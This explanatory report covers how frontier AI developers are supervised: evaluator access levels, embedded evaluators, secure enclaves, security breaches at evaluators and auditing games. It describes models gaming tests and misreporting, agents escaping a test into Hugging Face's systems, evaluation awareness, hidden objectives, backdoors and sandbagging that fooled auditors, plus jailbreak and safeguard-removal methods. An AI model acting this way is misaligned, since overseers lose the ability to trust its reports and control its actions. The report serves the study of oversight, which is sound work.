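# Inside Access and External Evaluation in the Supervision of Frontier AI Developers

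## What does supervising a frontier AI developer involve, and who could do it?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Supervising such a company means finding out what its models can do, how they behave and how carefully its staff handle them, and having some way to make it correct faults.

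The companies do much of the investigation themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) describes how all three test their own models before and after release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, regards outside assessment as a complement to this work, not a replacement, because internal teams know their systems deeply while outsiders bring independence and specialist expertise. The Forum has an interest in that view, but outside evaluators accept at least part of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, accepts that developers have far more context on their own training than a third party could feasibly build up. Those with the best evidence about a model's risks therefore work for the company that wants to sell it.

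### The information gap

A developer can study a model during training as well as afterward. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the file containing them has copied the model. A training run is the long computation that sets those numbers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, examine the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model when its output scores well. During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. If the finished model deceives its users, a researcher with twenty checkpoints can test each one to find roughly when the deception began.

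Many current models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Suppose a user asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests. The model may write in its chain of thought that changing the tests would be easier, change them, and then report that the program works. Someone who reads only the report would not know that the model changed the tests.

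A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable model from doing harm. In an example from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer whose model is good at hacking may make it decline hacking tasks for the general public.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give the example of Google, which used AI systems to generate more than a quarter of its new code. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Apollo Research points out that an internal system may have permission to modify code, execute commands and reach critical infrastructure under weaker constraints than the public version.

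Outsiders normally see only the finished product. Until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such tests come too late to catch harm during internal deployment, and they reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. The results may also mislead if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

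The law does little to narrow the gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that legal obligations apply mainly to external release, so outsiders learn about internal use only when companies choose to disclose it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers cannot assess the risks from voluntary disclosures alone, and proposes specific categories of information for companies to report.

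Even the victims of a failure may learn of it only from the developer. In summer 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts that two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The pace of research is also hard to see from outside because most of the research happens within the frontier companies, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

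Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. They have trade secrets and security to protect, and a leaked training method could help a competitor or an attacker. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators have secrets to protect too, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance can spoil the test. An outsider who asks for more access is asking the developer to accept real risks, and some disputes over access are about those risks.

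### Four tasks

The word "evaluation" covers several kinds of work that call for different evidence.

Measuring a capability means finding out whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network or help a novice with dangerous biology. Evaluators usually give the model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They often need only access to the model and enough time. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

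Checking a safety claim begins with something the developer asserts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds a whole design for inside evaluation on trying to verify or falsify such assertions. Four of them appear in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), all concerning subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors:

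- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it;
- the model never attempted it during internal deployment;
- monitoring would detect reasoning that leads to it.

The claim about internal deployment shows how much this task differs from capability testing. An evaluator could question the released model for a year and still not know whether an earlier version tried to disable a monitor in March, because the evidence is in the company's logs.

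Investigating an incident means working backwards from a known failure to its causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could recover a record of what the agents had done on its own machines, but explaining why they did it required material about their reasoning and training, which OpenAI held. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* outlines METR's proposed method for such inquiries, which includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

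Ordering a change means requiring a developer to delay a release, repair a safeguard or stop a training run.

Confusing these tasks makes people feel safer than they should. A model's low score on a biology test is no evidence that a company monitors its internal agents, and a thorough incident report does not oblige anyone to act on it. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House, promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Such a promise can cover measuring, checking and investigating, but it does not give the evaluator any power to give orders.

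Of the four, only ordering a change inherently requires legal authority. The other three need only the developer's agreement, and outside evaluators have mostly worked on that basis. No law required third-party evaluation when NPR examined the matter in autumn 2026; the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it. A developer could also promise in advance to follow an evaluator's verdict, but the evaluator would then have only the power that the promise gave it.

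However, a company that can refuse access can also decide how much to give. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Legal authority therefore matters for measuring, checking and investigating too, though less, because an evaluator needs it only when the developer refuses. Public bodies have this authority. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can compel companies to produce documents, and had opened an industry-wide inquiry by October 2026. California sued OpenAI the following month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to change its conduct, which a private evaluator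 cannot do.

### Three arrangements

External evaluation is the oldest of the three arrangements. An outside organisation tests the model from its own premises, with whatever access the developer provides. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model this way before its release in September 2026. SecureBio agreed to five business days, received four, and narrowed its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

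An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI and look at models during training, testing and internal deployment.

A central body is one organisation, usually public, that evaluates or supervises all the frontier developers in its jurisdiction. Government institutes that test models come closest to this today. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has described a testing schedule based on risk throughout a model's life. A model would be tested, for instance, whenever it overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks during training, or when its developer connects it to new tools after release.

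These descriptions mix two separate matters. "Embedded" describes where evaluators work and, loosely, what they can see, while "central" describes whom they answer to. A central body could test models remotely from a government office, or it could place its own staff inside each company, as bank supervisors do with resident teams of examiners at large banks. Anthropic has used the same comparison for its embedded evaluators. A private evaluator could also work remotely or on site. The question of whether embedded evaluators are better than a central body is therefore muddled, since a government inspector with a desk at OpenAI would be both embedded and central.

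Whether evaluators work on site is also an imperfect guide to what they can see. For a November 2026 report on the pace of Anthropic's research, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, although McCandlish described that work as separate from the company's embedded programme. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work on site and read raw chains of thought, but that their access is not comparable to an employee's.

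Who an evaluator answers to depends on who pays it, who can end its work, and who has the final say over what is published. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions. A government evaluator would answer to ministers or a legislature, who have their own aims.

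### From 2023 to late 2026

The early tests were informal. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, early access to several versions of the model. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, but could not fine-tune it (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. The ARC team, later renamed METR, covered both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023). In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, its leader, Barnes, described the aim as checking whether potentially dangerous systems are safe before they get access to the internet. Developers were not obliged to agree to such tests, and access over the following year was uneven. Google shared one Gemini model with outside groups only with its safety filters in place. For a February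 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, it let testers turn the filters down and gave them several weeks, but they still had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs.

By 2025 researchers such as Stix and colleagues were arguing that governments had overlooked internal deployment, and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 provided a concrete example. In September Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar pledge, and Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner. A METR team of six followed at Anthropic in October. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce was due to begin six weeks on site in early December.

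### Three criteria

Depth of access, consistency across developers and independence are the qualities on which these arrangements differ most.

Depth of access is the share of the developer's evidence that an evaluator can examine. It ranges from black-box access to a finished model to employee-level access, which is roughly what the developer's own risk-assessment staff have. Deep access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security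 firm Suzu Labs similarly argued that the six people on METR's team at Anthropic, who receive everything an employee receives, will use most of their capacity keeping up.

Supervision is consistent if two developers with the same fault would get the same verdict. That requires similar access, time and methods at each company, which separate negotiations are unlikely to produce. Mother Jones found that even within OpenAI, each of the four assessors has a different agreement. An evaluator that works with several developers can use the same methods at each, but Apollo Research warns that this depends on outside assessment becoming the norm rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative company.

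An evaluator is independent if it can reach an unwelcome finding and publish it without facing consequences later. Money is the obvious threat to this independence. Accenture, for example, also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms. The need for access can also compromise independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Personal ties are even harder to remove. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. A public inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small field.

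## What kinds of access can an evaluator be given?

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can learn a lot about how it behaves but very little about why. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access and sets out which tests each one permits. Black-box, grey-box and white-box access form a scale of how much of the model itself an evaluator can examine. Contextual access, or outside-the-box access in the paper's terms, concerns everything around the model, such as its training data. It does not fit on that scale, because an evaluator can have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

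### Black-box access

Black-box access is the usual arrangement for third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It is enough for running a test set, such as a few hundred questions on virology, or for trying one phrasing after another until the model answers a question it should refuse. An evaluator can also develop an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on the closed model being evaluated. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

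A black-box test can prove that a failure exists, but it provides only weak evidence that none does. Evaluators can't try every possible input, so they pick the ones they think are relevant. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, is even harder to find, because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could send a million prompts and miss it.

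Black-box access also prevents evaluators from testing the parts of a system separately. Commercial systems often have filters that screen what the user types and what the model writes. If such a system doesn't explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, declines to share it, or wrote an answer that a filter then blocked. The difference matters once someone gets around the filter. Asking the model for its reasons is little help, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

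### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, commonly the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A language model writes one token at a time and assigns these probabilities before choosing each one. An evaluator who can see them can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer to find how likely the model is to write it, without sampling many responses to see how often it appears. Bucknall and colleagues point out that statistically sound results then take far fewer resources. The method works best for answers the evaluator has already thought of, since a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

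White-box access gives the evaluator full use of the model's weights, activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune the model. Gradients show how a small change to an input would alter the output, so a search program can use them, instead of guessing, to find prompts that make the model fail. These prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly, which may expose a backdoor without their having to find its trigger.

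Fine-tuning helps show whether a capability is absent or suppressed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the capability may remain. The evaluator trains the model a little further on examples of complying with such requests, then repeats the original test. If a model that scored near zero on a weapons test now scores well, the first score was probably low because of refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed a model's safeguards almost entirely.

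They also give an example of what access to activations can add. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model panders to users by adjusting its answers to their politics. From outside, the evaluator can compare the answers that self-described liberals and conservatives receive, and hope that the comparison is representative. With inside access, the evaluator can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the information that this kind of pandering requires, though the classifier may also be too weak to find it.

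De facto white-box access lets evaluators run any procedure they like on the model but not copy its weights. It permits every testing technique that full white-box access does, so a developer worried only about theft of the weights has a weak case for refusing all tests of the model's internals.

Even full white-box access doesn't show whether the developer noticed warning signs during training, or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

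### Contextual access

Answering those questions requires contextual access, which can include source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, logs, the results of the developer's own tests and conversations with its staff. An evaluator who can search the training data can check whether a model solved a problem or reproduced a memorized answer. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making figures in documents. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones. Searches of public training sets have also turned up child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

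Records of how a developer trained a system can expose a bad decision before its effects become obvious. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how, around 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts in its news feed. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A whistleblower made the problem public in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula in 2017 might at least have asked the company to justify it.

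Records can't establish what the finished model will do, because the same data and training method can produce models that behave differently, depending on such things as the random numbers used at the start of training. Access to documents alone therefore leaves different gaps from access to the model alone. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators of incidents like the Hugging Face breach need both to run the models and to have deep access to the training data.

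### The case for black-box testing

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have, and that it has advantages over the alternatives. It produces evidence about the specific system that people will use, whereas the same training data and architecture could produce many different systems. Because it works across architectures, auditors can rerun the same test after a developer redesigns its model, and it is well suited to comparing developers. It also costs relatively little, exposes few trade secrets and lets auditors test situations that haven't happened yet.

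They don't think a black-box audit is always enough, because it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether its staff followed good practice. To decide what else an auditor needs, they suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test. A regulator would choose a presumption, for instance that the system complies with the law, and set tolerable rates of false alarms and missed violations. The auditor could then work out what evidence would overturn the presumption at those rates, and ask for the access needed to get it. They doubt that auditors often need the entire training pipeline, because no one can design a scalable audit around the peculiarities of every system.

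This is closer to the position of Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest, since one paper is about the minimum and the other is about what rigorous scrutiny requires. Both positions conflict with the view that the minimum is enough. Google came close to that view in 2021, when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act and claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code.

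Evaluation awareness undermines Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. Apollo Research (2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. Reading the chain of thought is a primary way to detect evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to conceal it better. A developer could also give evaluators a different version of the model from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests and behaved differently outside them. They propose giving each model version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that evaluators can confirm which version they tested.

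### Access levels AL1 to AL3

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the word concrete by separating model access, model information and time. It divides information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, because a company may be open about one and secretive about another. It then combines model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes the access granted at the level below.

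| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; checkpoints; "helpful-only" versions without training to refuse; chain of thought; ability to switch input and output filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; responses of safety classifiers | Full access to activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for each possible token); fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to input and output classifiers |
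| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; model specification; domains covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of datasets; how the company selected data and what safety protections it applied |
| Deployment settings | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Model context protocols (settings for tools, data and applications); inference-time settings | Architecture of the agent scaffolding, including safety steps for outside information |
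| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the company's tests, including conflicting results, dangerous propensities and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; classification metrics; architecture of filters and monitors, and refusal logic; performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; rules for employees' access |
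| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A loss function is the formula that developers try to minimise in training, and scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They match these levels to the standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the Code, but accept that others may read it differently.

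The summary labels can mislead. AL1 is labelled "minimal information" but includes a good deal about safeguards, and AL2 is labelled "substantial information" but adds nothing about training data, apparently because no company had disclosed more. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access. If a report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the evaluators could fine-tune the model, so the report should list the specific kinds of access they had.

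More access helps evaluators miss fewer dangers because each kind addresses a different reason for missing them. With a helpful-only model, refusals don't hide what the model knows. The chain of thought can reveal that a model performed below its ability, and fine-tuning can draw out an ability that prompting did not. The company's own test results show evaluators where the company has looked least carefully. More time lets evaluators fix a broken test and run it again, which also reduces false alarms. Experiments are needed to determine how much each of these helps in practice.

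One kind of access can't fully replace another. A complete description of the training data may not expose a backdoor that a white-box search would find, and neither makes up for a short deadline. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They believe developers could offer AL2 now, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown British and American government evaluators the architecture and known vulnerabilities of some safeguards. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

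### Giving access without giving away the model

The simplest way to keep weights from leaving a developer is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from work on OpenAI's premises. A secure room prevents visitors from copying a model onto their own machines, but they could still disclose a training method they have read about, so the developer also needs confidentiality agreements. Evaluators lose time to travel, are limited to the developer's equipment and opening hours, and can do little without the developer knowing.

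Company-owned devices offer some of the same protection without a special room. The developer issues a laptop and an account, and the files stay on machines that it manages. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the evaluator's role requires, and logs of every file opened and operation performed. These controls deter copying and help to trace leaks. They also let the developer follow the evaluation as it happens. If the log shows that an evaluator opened incident files from March, the developer can guess where the inquiry is heading. The evaluator may also be unable to install specialised tools or keep raw records to check later.

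A restricted interface lets evaluators work remotely while the developer runs the computation. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early, narrow example, in which the customer supplied training data and OpenAI changed the model on its own servers. In a more flexible design, evaluators write their tests using a mock version of the model and then submit the code to run on the real one. This stops them from taking the weights directly, but outputs can still leak information about the model. Log-probabilities can reveal the size of its internal layers, and some combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct parameters. A developer may therefore have good grounds for refusing a particular request, and Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling such disputes. The main drawback for evaluators is that they can't keep their tests secret, because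 in the flexible design the developer reads and approves all the test code.

Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a mutual privacy problem. It exists when the evaluator requires some of the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and the owner requires some of the information that the evaluator wants to keep private. The owner's model weights are often part of the problem. So are the evaluator's questions, because an owner who wants proof that evaluators are behaving properly will want to watch them, and will then see what they ask. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private ones away from the company's servers.

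Secure enclaves are designed to keep a developer's model weights from evaluators and the evaluators' prompts from the developer. An enclave is a protected part of a computer in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, which each party can use to check that it is the software they agreed to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a pilot on Google Cloud. Google loaded the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, loaded encrypted prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private set of prompts. A 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an obsolete model, and five rows of data.

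Encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost, and the legal agreements and code review took the most time. The protection was incomplete. Replacing Google's proprietary code proved too difficult, so AVERI accepted a setup in which it could not inspect everything. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. Most of the people who wrote up the pilot work for Google or for OpenMined, whose software it used, but they disclose these gaps plainly. The evaluators still received a black-box test, though with better secrecy. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

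A less technical answer is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and passes on only what each side needs. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to dislike the loss of control this would require. The intermediary would also hold both sides' secrets.

### Leaks

Every outsider with access is another possible route for a leak. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced its plan for a limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, together with details from a breach at the AI training company Mercor. Anthropic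 said it had no indication of any effect on its systems. The users reportedly gained use of the model but not its weights, though even use of a model that can hack is dangerous.

METR takes precautions against such failures. In February 2026 it described a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. Logins require hardware-backed authentication, most services accept only approved devices, and an automated system monitors for signs of intrusion. METR also trains new staff with mock questioning, and warns them that denying they have access to one model can reveal that they have access to another.

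The following month, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use a model. METR (2026) reported in August that a researcher with no access to sensitive material had put AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a web application written largely by AI. A flaw in the application silently disabled its login check. The attackers asked an agent for its key and spent three weeks using credits worth about $600,000. The key worked only for public models. The theft was hard to notice because METR was used to heavy traffic and strange errors from its own experiments, and it received no bill because the developer had provided the credits free.

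In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing credentials. At about the same time, METR's public transcript viewer contained a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished evaluation data. The viewer's database was supposed to exclude sensitive models, but some of their outputs had accidentally ended up in it. METR took the vulnerable service down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found it. METR believes the attackers never discovered the bug.

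The known damage was small, but within three months of METR publishing its controls, some of them had been bypassed through a personal server and a badly sorted database. A breach could also do more harm when evaluators have deeper access, because they need to examine model architectures, training processes and internal incidents, which METR places in its most sensitive category of information. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. It also had about $71 million in new funding commitments by August, according to METR, and many smaller evaluators could not match that spending.

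Information also leaks from developers themselves. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another. Financial auditors handle comparable secrets under confidentiality clauses, formal training and legal rules on conflicts of interest. An outside evaluator under similar rules might increase the risk of a leak no more than an additional employee would, though that is still an increase.

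To illustrate how a central body would change the risk, suppose that any organisation holding a developer's secrets has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. If a developer shares the same secrets with four evaluators, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent. Sharing them with one central body instead reduces the chance to 2 per cent. But if that body holds the secrets of five developers, a single breach exposes all five, whereas five separate evaluators would almost never all be breached in the same year. A government agency might have much better security than a nonprofit, but it would also attract much more capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services.

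The risk of theft depends heavily on where the body keeps its evidence. A private evaluator that stores material from several developers already puts it all in one place for an attacker to steal. A central body would hold far less worth stealing if its inspectors read records at each company and took away only their conclusions, though a list of every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would still be very valuable to an attacker.

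## Does deeper access find more problems?

The most direct way to test whether deeper access helps auditors find more problems is to plant a flaw in a model, have auditors look for it without telling them what it is, and see which tools help them find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. Unlike in a real evaluation, the flaw is known in advance, so the auditors' findings can be checked against it.

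### Planted flaws

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score well by means its developers did not intend and to conceal this objective. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

A game with four teams can show that auditors sometimes find a hidden objective, but not how often. If three of the four teams succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The game provides even weaker evidence about the effect of access. If one team has shallower access than the other three and only one team fails, it would be that team one time in four even if access made no difference. The same people also can't play again, because they now know the answer.

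Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, avoid the shortage of teams by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of open models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any is right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools.

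With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0 per cent. In it, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had been trained to conceal the secret. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other supplied the first words of the target's reply.

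The white-box tools helped much less. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the agent's success rate was between 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools. The worst tool added a pattern to the model's activations that was meant to make it more honest. Success fell to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

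Some white-box tools did lead the agent to flaws it would otherwise have missed. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent caught this once in 16 runs by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can label. The agent used features about regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. But it caught the same behaviour 15 times with two of the black-box tools. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder picked out directly relevant features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw them, but asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

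Evaluators may still need white-box access despite these results. An auditor with a model's weights can also use every black-box tool, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out. *AuditBench* measures only what today's white-box tools add for one fairly small AI auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better tool design could improve the results. The three most successful tools are labeled black-box, but they make the model continue raw text, which requires more than a chat window. A developer that offers evaluators only its ordinary chat product therefore rules them out.

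Black-box auditing seems to work best on models that readily disclose their problems. *How to train your model organism* tested audits on models with planted biases and found that black-box success was closely correlated with how readily a model stated its bias (0.79, where 1 would be perfect). *Pando* (2026) tests the same idea by controlling whether models explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. When they were false or missing, some white-box methods helped, notably one that uses gradients to trace which parts of an input affected the answer.

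This is encouraging for white-box access, since evaluators worry most about models that won't explain themselves truthfully. But on the most secretive models in *AuditBench*, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The results may differ because *AuditBench* didn't include the gradient method that did well in *Pando*, or because the two teams made their models differently. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary a great deal with the training method, and that no one knows whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Planting a flaw with a little extra training can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations, so real flaws may be harder for white-box tools to find than planted ones.

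### Models that hide their ability

Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so an auditor could never wrongly flag a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by including both models that sandbagged and models that did not. A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak did it only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to attract suspicion.

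A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, in this case one associated with deception. The team judged one model out of five correctly, which is worse than guessing. It wrongly identified all three models that weren't sandbagging, and it called Cedar, which was, "the only model that should be deployed". The probes had flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives. The team couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, so it relied mostly on its prompting results.

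In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on one worked example from a test and checked whether the model's score on the rest of the test jumped. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team caught it. The team also cleared one of the innocent models, but its total of correct verdicts rose only to two out of five because it dropped its earlier, correct accusation against Oak. Training Oak on other subjects had not improved its hacking, which the team took as a sign of innocence. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. When Taylor and colleagues did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

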